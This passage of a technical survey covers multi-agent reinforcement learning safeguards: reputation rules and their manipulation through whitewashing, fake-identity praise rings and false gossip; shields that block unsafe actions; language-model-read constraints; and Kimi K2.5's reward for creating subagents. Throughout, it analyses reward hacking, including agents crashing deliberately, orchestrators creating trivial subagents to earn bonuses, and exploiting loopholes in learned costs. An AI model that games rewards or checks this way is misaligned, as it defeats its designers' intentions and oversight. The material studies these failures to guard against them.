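All these arrangements assume that the record belongs to the right agent and describes what it did. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) lists several attacks on that assumption. In one, called whitewashing, an agent with a bad record abandons its identity and returns under a new one. If newcomers start with a good label, an agent can refuse every request, re-register after each refusal and keep receiving help.

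The usual remedy is to distrust newcomers until they have "paid their dues", which penalizes honest newcomers for the conduct of others. In the donation game, each one loses b = 5 points on average by starting with a bad label instead of a good one. A registration fee may cost them less, since it only has to exceed the 1 point that a refusal saves. An honest agent pays the fee once, while a whitewasher pays it after every refusal.

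Under simple standing or stern judging, someone could also get around a distrust of newcomers if agents can choose their partners. Both rules give a good label to any donor who refuses a bad recipient, even if the donor is bad too. Someone could therefore register two new identities and have each refuse the other, and both would become good without helping anyone.

A third-order rule can prevent this by treating bad donors differently. Of the leading eight, only Staying and a rule called Judging keep a bad donor bad whatever it does to a bad recipient, so it can recover only by helping a good one. However, honest newcomers then have to wait until they meet a good recipient to earn a good reputation.

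An agent can also keep its identity and exploit a good reputation when the stakes are high. A good label is worth 5 points here, so it can't deter a betrayal that gains more than that. In a market, a seller could deal honestly in many small sales and then cheat in a large one. Glynatsi and colleagues' analysis suggests making a bad label harder to lose, which makes a good one worth more. But an agent that makes an honest mistake then also takes longer to recover.

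### Praise between accomplices

Someone who controls several identities can have them praise one another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that uses identities A, B and C to report good dealings with its own identity D. None of the 16 rules can detect this, because each report describes a donor helping a good recipient. Real transfers don't solve the problem either, since the points one identity gives away go to another with the same owner.

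*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines ERC-8004, a blockchain-based system that gives AI agents public identities and lets others rate them. It looks for suspicious groups of reviewers, whose accounts had received their first funds from the same source. In the largest groups, reviewers tended to rate many agents with similar scores and repeated tags. Deleting the suspicious ratings mostly didn't raise or lower agents' scores, but it left many agents with no ratings for buyers to use.

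A different remedy is to count praise only if it is connected to someone the buyer already trusts. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 66 million payments by AI agents, worth $6.1 million in total. It rated each provider by following chains of payments from the buyer's existing trusted network. In one version, the rating depends on the maximum flow, which is the most that could pass along all the chains together if each link had a limited capacity. Payments within a ring of fake identities add nothing to the rating unless money from the trusted network also reaches the ring.

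In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20 percent of those buyers' total spending. Ramji and colleagues estimate that these ratings are about 23 times harder to manipulate than those from a standard method based on similarity between buyers. However, an honest provider with no links to a buyer's network would presumably get no useful rating from this method either.

### Mistakes and false reports

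Some records are wrong by accident. Suppose all agents are discriminators and 1 percent of new labels are wrong. Under image scoring, donors are labeled good for helping and bad for refusing. Because discriminators help only agents labeled good, each donor in effect copies the label of the agent it meets. Mistakes therefore spread, and in the long run only half of the agents are labeled good. Under simple standing and stern judging, a discriminator earns a good label whichever kind of agent it meets, so 99 percent of agents are labeled good.

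This advantage depends on everyone seeing the same labels. If agents keep private opinions, a donor acts on its own view of the recipient, while an observer judges the act by the observer's view. Under stern judging, any disagreement about the recipient gives the donor a bad label, because the donor has either helped someone the observer considers bad or refused someone the observer considers good. Under simple standing, only the refusal counts against the donor. Under image scoring, the observer's opinion of the recipient makes no difference.

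A simplified calculation shows how quickly stern judging can fail. Suppose each agent holds a good opinion of 99 percent of the others, and that these opinions are independent. Two agents then agree about a third with probability 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.98, which becomes the new share of good opinions. Repeating the step gives 0.96, 0.93 and 0.86, and after eight steps the share is about 0.5, the same as if opinions were random. In Pires and colleagues' simulations with private opinions, the judgements of Llama 3.3 70B, the model closest to stern judging, led to almost no cooperation. Those of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which were close to image scoring, sustained a moderate amount.

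One remedy is a public institution that announces a single label for each agent. According to *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, a designer can choose the institution's size and strictness so that any of the four common rules supports at least as much cooperation as stern judging normally does. But agents have to accept the institution's labels, and anyone who corrupts it can change every reputation at once.

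Relying instead on witnesses becomes harder as a group grows. When an average of ten players saw each act in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, cooperative strategies made up 90 percent of a population of 20 but only 18 percent of a population of 100.

Deliberate false reports are more dangerous under the repaired rules than under image scoring. Simple standing and stern judging excuse a refusal if the recipient is labeled bad, so an agent could spread a lie about a recipient and then refuse to help it without losing its own good label. Stern judging would also penalize anyone who helped the victim. The agent creates the condition that the rule checks, as did the robot that knocked over a colleague to rescue it.

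Zhu and colleagues tested lying in the gossip experiment by adding two agents that always refused to help, praised each other and falsely criticized everyone else. With most of the models, the honest agents still earned more on average than the liars. The honest agents compared the messages with their own experience and stopped helping the liars after repeated refusals. This remedy works only after some agents have lost points to the liars, and an agent with little experience has little to check the gossip against.

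## Forbidding actions: logic shields and constraints read by a language model

Most of the rules described so far penalize conduct, and an agent will still break them whenever it gains more reward than the penalty takes away. Suppose a warehouse robot loses 1 point per step and 30 points for a collision. If ramming another robot out of the way saves 40 steps, it gains 10 points by doing so. A shield prevents the robot from choosing the collision, however many points it would gain.

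A designer could also increase the penalty for an unwanted action. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, with pairs of agents that had to cross four small grid maps without hitting each other. Each agent learned independently by Q-learning. Larger penalties did not reliably eliminate collisions, and the agents took more steps to reach their targets. In two of the maps, they gave up on reaching their targets to avoid the penalty. Agents also have to collide a number of times before they learn about the penalty.

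### From a written rule to a shield

Take the earlier warehouse rule about the alarm and the storeroom. Designers often write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds words such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic:

always (if the alarm goes off duty, the storeroom stays closed until the alarm is back on duty).

This is a safety rule, meaning that any violation happens at a definite moment, so a finite-state machine can detect it. Here the machine needs three states: "alarm on", "alarm off" and "violated". It has the same kind of memory as a reward machine, but the designer uses it to decide which actions to allow instead of how many points to give.

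ElSayed-Aly and colleagues build a shield from such a rule roughly as follows:

1. Translate the rule into a finite-state machine.
2. Write a simplified model of the environment that shows which actions can lead to which situations. It needs only the details that matter for safety.
3. Combine the two, so that each combined state records both the situation and the machine's state.
4. Delete the states that violate the rule. Then delete every state in which no available action is certain to avoid the deleted ones, and repeat until nothing changes.
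5. In each remaining state, allow only actions that can't lead to a deleted state.

The repetition in step 4 makes the shield look ahead. Suppose a robot at full speed needs two squares to stop. Once it is one square from a colleague at that speed, every action leads to a collision, so the shield has to intervene earlier.

In the alarm example, the shield stops every robot from opening the storeroom door whenever the machine is in the "alarm off" state. This applies no matter which robot switched off the alarm, so two robots can no longer evade the rule by splitting the offence between them. But the shield must check the robots' actions together, because one robot could switch off the alarm in the same step that another opens the door.

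### One shield for the team, or several

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues first tested a centralised shield, which checks the team's joint action. If the joint action is unsafe, the shield changes as few agents' actions as possible and penalises the agents it corrected. The only rule they tested was collision avoidance, which depends only on the agents' current positions and actions and so needs no memory. The same construction would also work with a rule about past conduct.

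CQ-learning is an algorithm that takes the other agent into account only where conflicts arise. After training, agents using it averaged between 0.2 and 0.9 collisions on the four maps without the shield, and none with it. With the shield, they also earned more reward on three of the maps, most clearly on one where the average rose from 30 to 74.

The difficulty is again that the number of joint states and actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not build centralised shields for more than two agents on these maps.

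Their alternative was a set of factored shields, each responsible for one block of the map. An agent can cross a border only if the shields on both sides allow it, and otherwise stays put. This worked with four agents in a navigation task. Over 20,000 training episodes, unshielded agents collided about 207 times in one layout and 14,419 times in another, while shielded agents never collided. In the second layout, though, the unshielded agents earned more reward.

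Dividing a shield by area works for collisions because each one happens in a single place. Dividing a shield that enforces a history rule carries the same risk as dividing a reward machine. If the alarm and the storeroom are in different areas, the designer has to pass the alarm's status between the shields.

### Shields that rely on promises

A team may also have to act without any central component, with a separate shield for each agent. In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) use a small example to show how this can be too restrictive. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only (1, 1) is unsafe. Choosing 1 might mean entering a narrow aisle. If each shield must keep the team safe whatever the other agent does, neither agent may ever enter, even when the best safe outcome is for the first to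 enter while the second waits.

Adalat and colleagues solve this with contracts. The second agent's shield enforces a promise that the agent will wait, so the first agent's shield can allow the first agent to enter. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) presented an earlier method for teams whose dependencies run in one direction, so that no two agents rely on each other. Adalat and colleagues remove that restriction by checking all the promises at once. They keep only the states in which every combination of the agents' allowed actions is safe.

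One of the six test environments uses a promise about past conduct. Two agents stand on pressure plates that hold doors open, while a third runs through the doors to a goal. The safety rule requires the runner to have a way back at all times until it reaches the goal. Each holder promises not to leave its plate before the runner reaches the goal, and the environment records any breach. Without these promises, the runner's shield had to keep it out of the doorways. In three of the six environments, including this one, no set of separate shields could satisfy the chosen rule without contracts.

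The method searches for contracts automatically. In the largest environments, it considered up to 12,001 candidates and certified up to 390. During training, a selector tries the certified contracts and increasingly picks those under which the team earns the most reward. Its choices can't break the written rule, since every certified contract satisfies it. But if the rule has a gap, the selector will tend to favour contracts that let the team gain reward by exploiting it.

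A shield also needs enough information about the current situation. In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) built shields for agents that see only nearby squares and can't communicate. Each shield records what its agent has observed and keeps a list of the situations the team could be in. The table shows their results for two agents choosing at random among their allowed actions on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles.

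| Shield | Range of sight | Collision | Shield failure | Both reached targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.7% | 0% | 27.3% |
| Cautious | 2 squares | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| Permissive | 2 squares | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| Permissive | None | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |

A shield failure means the shield had no action left that it could guarantee was safe. The cautious shield avoided this mostly by keeping agents where they were, which is safe but useless. These shields use memory to work out where the other agent might be, but the rule they enforce, that two agents may not occupy the same square, concerns only the present.

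All these guarantees assume that the designer's model includes everything that can happen. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this assumption for a single agent. Its method can estimate the environment's probabilities from samples, and then requires the rule to hold with a chosen probability in the worst case consistent with those estimates. This guarantee is weaker, but it doesn't depend on knowing the exact probabilities beforehand.

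### Making unsafe actions less likely

A strict shield needs a yes-or-no answer for each action, whereas a probabilistic logic shield works with the probability that the action is safe. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chatterji and Acar (2024) applied such shields to several agents, each with its own. Let π(a|s) be the probability that an agent's policy chooses action a in state s. A short hand-written logic program supplies P(safe|s, a), the probability that this action is safe. The shielded policy is then

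π⁺(a|s) = π(a|s) × P(safe|s, a) / P(safe|s),

where P(safe|s) is the sum of π(a|s) × P(safe|s, a) over all actions. Dividing by this sum makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

For a warehouse robot, the numbers might be:

| Action | Original probability | Probability of being safe | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Wait | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
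| Deliver | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

The robot's overall chance of acting safely rises from 0.52 to about 0.86. The formula can never lower this chance, because it moves probability towards the safer actions. But Chatterji and Acar point out that this guarantee applies to the average, not to any single step. The robot still pushes someone in about one step out of ten.

Training can also work against the shield. If pushing earns a high reward, the underlying policy could learn to push with probability 0.99 and wait with probability 0.01. Multiplying these by the safety probabilities gives 0.099 and 0.009, so the shielded robot pushes 92 percent of the time. To discourage this, Chatterji and Acar add a penalty to the training objective when the overall chance of acting safely is low. A soft shield therefore still depends partly on a penalty, and it completely rules out only actions with a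 safety probability of exactly 0.

They use "safe" broadly, to include cooperating or following a chosen strategy. Only two of their main shields read the past:

| Game | What the shield reads | Reads the past? |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, "always hunt stag" | The current action | No |
| Stag hunt, mixed strategy | The agent's own last 50 actions | Yes |
| Centipede | The current action | No |
| Public goods, two players | The average of past multipliers | Yes, but not past conduct |
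| Stag hunt on a grid | Current positions and action | No |

In the stag hunt, two agents earn 4 points each if both hunt the stag, while hunting hares earns a safe 2. An agent that hunts the stag alone does badly. Unshielded agents settled on hares and earned 1.99 per round, while agents whose shield forbade hares earned 4.00. In the centipede game, a shared pot grows until one agent stops the game and takes slightly more than half. Agents whose shield forbade stopping earned 100.5, compared with 42.8 for unshielded agents using the same algorithm. Both results are unsurprising because the shield left each agent only one action.

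The agents had more to learn in the grid version. Catching the stag together earned 10 points each, harvesting a plant earned 2, and attacking the stag alone lost 2. Unshielded agents scored about 16 per episode in testing. A weak shield, which took effect only near the stag, raised this to 80. A strong shield raised it to 393 by also steering agents towards the stag and making them wait there for a partner, but this required the designer to write down most of the winning strategy.

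The mixed-strategy shield is the only one in the table that uses an agent's past conduct, and its published formula has a flaw. The target is to hunt the stag 60 percent of the time and hares 40 percent. The shield scores how unsafe each action is by the difference between its share of the last 50 actions and its target share. If an agent has hunted the stag 40 times out of 50, the stag's share is 0.8 instead of 0.6, and the hare's is 0.2 instead of 0.4. Both differ by 0.2, so both actions are 0.8 safe and the reweighting changes nothing. This happens whenever there are two actions and a full record, because the two differences are always equal.

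Even so, Chatterji and Acar report that agents with this shield hunted the stag 58 percent of the time, while unshielded agents did so 1 percent of the time. Their code may differ from the formula, or something else in training may have produced the result. A rule that counted only overuse would steer the agent correctly, because in the example the stag would be 0.8 safe and the hare completely safe.

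In the two-player public goods game, agents decide whether to invest coins, and the game multiplies the investment by a random number and splits the result equally between them. The shield based agents' decisions on the average multiplier so far instead of the current one. This made their behaviour steadier, but when the average was 0.5, they earned slightly less than unshielded agents because they didn't invest in the occasional profitable round.

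### When only some agents have a shield

Chatterji and Acar also ran the public goods game with five agents and shielded anywhere from none to all of them, with a shield that made an agent invest every time. When the average multiplier was between 1 and 5, the group's average reward rose with the number of shielded agents.

An average payoff can hide individual losses. With a multiplier of 2.5, each invested coin returns half a coin to each of the five players, so the investor loses half a coin while the other four gain two coins in total. A shielded agent therefore subsidizes the unshielded agents it plays with, much as the agents trained never to defect against a cooperator did when they chose defectors as partners.

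The unshielded agents cooperated more when all the agents used the same neural network, because training the shielded agents also changed the network that the others used. This happened even when the average multiplier was 0.5, which means that investing loses coins for the whole group. In the grid stag hunt, shielding two of the five agents was enough for a team with fully shared networks to cooperate clearly more than teams that shared less. A designer who trains the whole team can use this effect, but it is no reason to expect a shielded agent to improve the conduct of another company's agents.

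### A factory specification written as penalties

Blocking actions can leave agents in a deadlock. *SAT-MARL* (Ritz, Phan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of several agents that need to leave through one exit. Blocking can prevent collisions but doesn't teach the agents to take turns. Instead of blocking actions, Ritz and colleagues turned a factory's specification into rewards and penalties.

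Their simulated factory was a 5 × 5 grid of machines. Up to eight agents each carried an item to the machines it needed and then to the exit, within 50 steps. An agent gained 1 point for each finished task and lost:

- 0.1 for every step
- 0.1 for trying to leave the marked paths
- 0.2 for queueing at a machine, which discouraged using the wrong ones
- 0.4 for a collision
- 1 for moving during an emergency stop.

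All these penalties respond to what an agent does in the current step, so none is a history rule.

The penalties for the first three kinds of violation (paths, machines and collisions) reduced violations with both four and eight agents. They did not slow the agents down when there were four, but with eight the agents took longer to finish, probably because they had to compete for machines and paths and so had to wait more often to obey the specification.

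The emergency stop conflicted directly with the agents' task, because an agent could finish sooner by ignoring it. Six agents trained with every penalty from the start learned to obey the stop but failed to finish within 50 steps. When Ritz and colleagues introduced some of the penalties halfway through training, the agents learned to obey the stop and finish in time. With eight agents and no emergency stop, adding penalties gradually also helped independent learners, but helped less with two algorithms that train agents on a team reward.

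Ritz and colleagues calculated all rewards as differences in potential, like the shaping rewards described earlier, and used no separate main reward. In the emergency experiment, they also set γ to 1 and the potential at the end of each episode to 0. The terms then cancel, so every episode has the same total reward whether or not the agents obey, and a perfect learner would have no reason to obey. The agents may have obeyed anyway because each penalty arrived immediately, while the compensating reward came only at the end, when it was harder to train their networks to link it to the violation.

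### Learning a shield from violations

The shields described so far need a written rule and a model of the environment. *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2025) uses neither. Neural networks learn which actions to block, using only a signal from the environment that a joint action has caused a violation.

Each agent i has a network that gives every action a score Fᵢ between 0 and 1, and the shield allows actions that score above 0.5. The training combines these scores into a joint score,

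F = max(D, the lowest of the agents' scores),

where D is another learned function of the state and the joint action. Training moves F towards 1 for safe joint actions and towards 0.01 for violations.

In the narrow aisle, two robots that enter together collide, so F for that combination should fall to 0.01. F can't be lower than the lowest individual score, so at least one robot must get a score of 0.01 or less for entering, and its shield then stops it from entering. If that is the second robot, the first can still enter. The second robot would be safe entering alone, so D lets the joint score be 1 in that case while the robot's own score stays low. The network thus learns which robot gives way, whereas Adalat and colleagues use a contract to decide this. A further constraint ensures that every agent always has at least one allowed action.

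Melcer and colleagues tested the method in a navigation task and two small kitchens from a simulated cooking game. In all three, the number of unsafe actions per episode fell to zero. Some violations had to occur first, because the shield is learned from them.

The navigation task also produced a case of reward hacking. Agents lost a little reward at every step and a collision ended the episode, so they initially learned to crash into each other immediately, even though a collision carried a large penalty. The learned shield soon blocked the crashes, and the agents then found their goals. Agents without the shield took longer to stop crashing.

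In the kitchens, unshielded agents were still colliding late in training. Agents with a large added penalty stopped moving and failed to learn the task. Shielded agents earned nearly as much as unshielded ones, and the small difference may be because the shield blocked some safe actions. A learned shield can also make the opposite error and allow a dangerous action that rarely or never went wrong in the data it learned from.

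Unlike a shield built from a correct model, the method does not guarantee safety from the first step. It also assumes that every agent sees the full state and that a safe joint action is always available. The second assumption fails when a robot is moving too fast to stop. The method also still needs a way to detect violations. Collisions are easy to detect, but detecting a staged rescue would require a record of who pushed the victim, so the designer would have to write the history rule anyway.

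### Rules in ordinary English

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, let people state the rule in their own words. Their method, SMALL, turns a sentence such as "avoid the blue circles" into a cost in four steps:

1. A language model shortens the rule to one clear sentence.
2. A hand-written program describes each agent's current observation in words.
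3. An encoder, a network that turns text into a list of numbers, processes both texts. A similarity score shows how relevant the rule is to the agent's situation.
4. A small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, reads the rule and the observation and answers 1 for a violation or 0 for none.

When the model reports a violation, the cost equals the similarity score, with negative scores counted as 0. Otherwise the cost is 0. Training then maximizes the reward minus λ times the cost, where λ sets how heavily violations count. SMALL therefore penalizes violations but, unlike a shield, doesn't block them.

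Wang and colleagues compared versions of the method on a task in which two simulated four-legged robots had to reach targets while avoiding hazards. They counted true violations separately and did not give the agents that count during training.

| Version | Reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no cost | 12.5 | 22.4 |
| SMALL | 11.6 | 5.8 |
| SMALL with random numbers for the rule | 13.9 | 34.5 |
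| SMALL without the violation answer | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| SMALL without the observation program | 7.9 | 9.6 |

SMALL cut violations by about three-quarters and reduced reward slightly, by an amount within the variation between runs. The agents in the first row also received the encoded rule, but their training did not reward them for obeying it. The comparison therefore shows that the learned cost is better than no cost, but it does not test the learned cost against a good hand-written one.

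The other rows show the effects of misinterpreting the rule. When random numbers replaced the meaning of the rule, the agents broke it more often than agents with no cost. Without the violation answer, the method treated any situation related to the rule as an offence. The robots broke the rule slightly less often but became so cautious that they lost more than half of their reward. If a language model wrongly answered 0 in some situation, the agents could break the rule there without incurring a cost, and training would encourage them to exploit this loophole.

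SMALL also reduced violations in a driving simulation based on four rules from the UK Highway Code, although in some cases the agents earned 10 to 15 percent less reward. Wang and colleagues state that the method gives no formal safety guarantee.

Its cost depends only on the current observation, so it can't enforce a rule such as "keep left unless overtaking", which also depends on what the car did earlier. A car alone in the right-hand lane may have just overtaken another car or may have been there for several minutes. A finite-state machine could record when the car last overtook, and the program that describes the observation could include that time.

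Wang and colleagues suggest combining SMALL with a shield that operates while the agents act. Someone would then have to write the rule in logic or check a language model's translation of it, but could do so once, before training. SMALL instead relies on the model to interpret the rule correctly at every step.

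## Kimi K2.5: stopping an orchestrator from creating useless subagents

A shield can forbid an action only if someone can tell beforehand that the action is wrong, but the value of creating a subagent depends on what the subagent does afterward. Moonshot AI faced this problem with Kimi K2.5, a language model it released in January 2026 that can act as an orchestrator and divide a task among as many as 100 subagents. Moonshot AI rewarded the model for creating subagents and added a simple history rule to discourage useless ones.

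### One learner and its frozen subagents

The model's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), calls the training method Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL). Besides the usual tools for searching the web and running code, the orchestrator has one tool that creates a subagent with a name and a written role, and another that assigns it a task. The orchestrator can launch several subagents at once, and each returns a single message when it finishes.

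Training updates only the orchestrator. The subagents run on fixed copies of the model from earlier in training, and the training algorithm treats their messages as observations, much like search results. Moonshot AI chose this design partly to avoid the credit problem that allows free-riding, since the final answer doesn't show which subagents contributed.

Freezing the subagents also keeps them from learning to help the orchestrator exploit its reward, for instance by reporting success too early. But the orchestrator writes their instructions, so it could still learn to give them tasks that earn it bonuses.

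### The three parts of the reward

Orchestrators trained this way often do all the work themselves even when they could delegate, a failure Moonshot AI calls serial collapse. An orchestrator that is still bad at dividing work probably gets worse results when it delegates, so training discourages delegation before the orchestrator learns to do it well.

To prevent this, Moonshot AI used the reward

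r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf.

- r_perf measures how well the orchestrator completed the whole task.
- r_parallel rewards it for creating subagents.
- r_finish rewards it according to the share of assigned subtasks that the subagents complete.
- λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that set the size of the two bonuses.

The purpose of r_finish is to prevent the pseudo-parallelism that r_parallel would otherwise encourage, which Moonshot AI calls spurious parallelism.

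The finish term is a history rule because it depends on what happened to subagents the orchestrator created earlier in the run. It needs only two totals, the number of subtasks assigned and the number completed. If up to 100 subagents get one subtask each, a reward machine could store every possible pair of totals in 5,151 states. The orchestrator can work out both totals from its own record of the run, unlike the warehouse robots, which couldn't see who had pushed whom.

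Moonshot AI did not publish the weights or the exact formulas, so the numbers and formulas in this example are invented. λ₁ is 0.1 and λ₂ is 0.2. r_parallel is the number of subagents divided by 40, and r_finish is the share of subagents that finish. The orchestrator gets 1 point for completing the task and succeeds 60 percent of the time in every case, so r_perf averages 0.6.

| Subagents | Creation bonus | Finish bonus | Task | Total |
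|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 useful | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| 4 useful, 36 that never finish | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 4 useful, 36 with trivial subtasks | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Without the finish bonus, the 36 subagents that never finish would raise the total from 0.61 to 0.70. With the bonus, they lower the total from 0.81 to 0.72, so the bonus discourages the orchestrator from creating subagents and then neglecting them.

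The rule doesn't prevent trivial subtasks, because it checks whether each subtask succeeded but not whether the task needed it. If the orchestrator asks 36 subagents to add two numbers, they all finish almost at once and the orchestrator gets both bonuses in full.

The finish term could also discourage useful work. Suppose an orchestrator sends ten subagents to search ten archives for a rare document, and only one finds it. If the other nine count as failures, the finish rate is 10 percent, even though searching all ten archives was sensible. Whether they count as failures depends on the definition of finishing. Moonshot AI refers to the "successful completion" of subtasks, whereas Zhang says the term rewards subagents for reaching termination, which a subagent could do by giving up.

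### Critical Steps

Moonshot AI also changed how it measures the length of a run. It divides a run into stages. In each stage, the orchestrator acts, usually for one step, and may launch a group of subagents that work at the same time. The stage lasts as long as its slowest subagent, so the length of a run with T stages is

Critical Steps = Σₜ (S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t)), for t = 1 to T.

S_main(t) is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t, and S_sub,i(t) is the number taken by subagent i.

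Suppose a task needs 40 steps of work. The orchestrator can do it alone, or use one step to launch subagents and another to combine their results. The idle subagents in the table stop after one step.

| Division of the work | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| No subagents | 40 | 40 |
| 4 subagents with 10 steps each | 12 | 42 |
| The same 4, plus 36 idle subagents | 12 | 78 |
| 4 subagents with 25, 5, 5 and 5 steps | 27 | 42 |
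| 40 subagents with 1 step each | 3 | 42 |

Adding 36 idle subagents doesn't shorten the run, because the four working subagents still need 10 steps each. Dividing the work unevenly also saves much less time than dividing it evenly.

During training, Moonshot AI limited critical steps instead of total steps. With a limit of 20, an orchestrator couldn't finish this task alone but could finish it with four subagents, so it had a reason to delegate even without a bonus. Moonshot AI strengthened this incentive by choosing tasks that a single agent would struggle to complete within its limits, such as searching many independent sources. The prompts did not tell the orchestrator to work in parallel.

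However, Critical Steps doesn't penalize useless subagents either. The 36 idle ones nearly double the total work but leave the measure at 12, so while λ₁ is above zero, the creation bonus can still make them worth adding.

Zhang describes r_parallel as a reward for genuine speedup over working serially. Moonshot AI's technical report and the launch announcement on Kimi's website instead call it an "instantiation reward", meaning a reward for creating subagents. In the example, four subagents finish 3.3 times as fast as a single agent, and adding 36 idle ones doesn't change that figure, so a reward for speedup would give the orchestrator no reason to add them. Moonshot AI's label therefore fits better with its decision to add r_finish.

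A speedup measure can also have loopholes, depending on what it compares. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), a November paper about training an orchestrator for research tasks, compares the time a system's run takes with the time all the same work would take in sequence. By that measure, the four useful subagents give a speedup of 42/12 = 3.5, and adding the 36 idle ones raises it to 78/12 = 6.5. The paper warns that redundant subagents can inflate the figure. Its training method rewards only the final result, not speedup.

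### Why the bonuses shrink to zero

Moonshot AI gradually reduced (annealed) λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training so that the final policy would optimize only r_perf. In the invented example, all three plans then earn 0.60, so the orchestrator no longer gains from adding trivial subtasks.

Giving the bonuses small weights would not be enough to stop the orchestrator from creating useless subagents. For each problem, the training algorithm generates several attempts and compares each one's reward with their average. If all the attempts succeed, or all fail, r_perf may be the same for each, and their rewards then differ only in the bonuses. In that case, even a very small creation bonus would push the orchestrator towards creating more subagents.

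The bonuses also aren't potential-based shaping, so the proof that such shaping leaves the best policy unchanged doesn't apply to them. Annealing still makes the final reward correct, but it doesn't automatically undo what the orchestrator learned earlier. Once both weights are zero, a plan with 36 trivial subtasks earns as much as one without them, unless the extra messages make the final answer worse, so an orchestrator that had learned to add trivial subtasks might keep doing so.

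If the bonuses disappear before the orchestrator can divide work well, it may return to doing everything itself, but if they last too long, it has more time to learn to exploit them. Zhang notes that Moonshot AI has not disclosed when or how quickly it reduced the bonus weights, and that nobody has a theory of how to choose such a schedule. Zhang suggests basing the schedule on a measurable sign that learning has converged instead of on the number of training steps, but found no surveyed method that does this.

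Moonshot AI reports that accuracy and the level of parallelism both rose gradually during training. If parallelism was still rising after the bonuses had almost disappeared, that would be good evidence that delegation was useful in its own right. Without knowing when the bonuses were reduced, we can't tell from the curves whether this happened.

### What the results do and don't isolate

Moonshot AI tested the finished system on BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, and WideSearch, which requires collecting many items from different sources. The company also used its own set of large tasks, such as reading more than 100 documents.

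| Test | Kimi K2.5 alone | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot AI's own test | 41.6 | 58.3 |

On WideSearch, a single agent needed 3 to 4.5 times as many critical steps as the system with subagents to reach the same score. The gap was largest at the highest target score. This is strong evidence that delegation saves time on tasks that divide easily.

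Most of the improvement on BrowseComp can be achieved without subagents. A single agent can run out of room for its accumulated search results, and Moonshot AI counted those attempts as failures. When the company let the single agent discard its history after reaching a size limit, the score rose from 60.6 to 74.9. Subagents added only 3.5 points to that, and the system with subagents could use far more computation because each one could take up to 100 steps.

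These comparisons are between an orchestrator with subagents and a model working alone, so they don't test the finish term. Testing it would require training another orchestrator with λ₂ set to zero and counting the useless subagents each one creates. The technical report includes this kind of experiment for the timing of image training but not for the PARL reward. Moonshot AI's account of why it added r_finish is credible, but there is no published measurement of how much difference the term made.

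A later benchmark, *SwarmBench* (2026), gives some reason for doubt. It measured how many subagents different orchestrators ran at once and how much time this saved. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. Kimi K2.5 may still create some subagents that contribute little, or it may divide work unevenly, as in the example where one subagent takes 25 steps.

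### Later versions and other orchestrators

Moonshot AI kept the approach as it expanded the system. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, can direct up to 300 subagents, and Kimi K3 now powers the service. *Agent Swarm*, Moonshot AI's help page for users, still describes a reward based on the quality of the result, the "true parallelism achieved" and the share of subtasks completed. The wording of the parallelism term is closer to Zhang's description than to "instantiation reward", but the page gives no formula, so it isn't clear whether Moonshot AI changed the term or only its name.

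The BrowseComp result is already out of date as a measure of what subagents add. When Kimi announced K3 in July 2026, it reported a score of 90.4 with a much larger context window and no context management, and did not describe the score as coming from a team of subagents.

*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) uses a different method to discourage useless delegation. It gives the orchestrator an all-or-nothing bonus if the number of calls in a round reaches a threshold. An orchestrator can still make trivial calls to reach the threshold, but further calls don't increase the bonus. In the invented example, a threshold of four would remove the reason to add 36 more subagents.

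Penalizing work addresses the problem more directly. *AOrchestra* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the orchestrator's performance, which can cover the text it generates, its tool calls, the time taken or the money spent. A penalty on total work would lower the orchestrator's reward for creating the 36 idle subagents, even though they don't add critical steps. *E³-Orch* (2026) also keeps its subagents frozen and combines a penalty with rewards for performance and for well-formed, executable plans. However, the penalty also applies to useful subagents, so if it is too high, the orchestrator may go back to working alone.

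Another option is to give bonuses only when the whole task succeeds. *ParaAgent* (2026) does this for an agent that learns to make several tool calls at once. The agent earns a bonus if its plan and actions respect the dependencies between the tools it has chosen, but an "outcome gate" withholds positive bonuses when the result is poor. Without the gate, the agent could earn them for a consistent plan that omitted a tool the task needed. On ToolBench, one of the two benchmarks, removing the gate reduced success more than removing any other part of the reward. PARL has no comparable published test.

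An outcome gate would reduce the gain from trivial subtasks but not eliminate it. If the bonuses in the invented example counted only in the 60 percent of runs that succeed, the plan with four useful subagents would average 0.726 and the plan with 36 trivial subtasks would average 0.78. The gain would be 0.054, compared with 0.09 without the gate.

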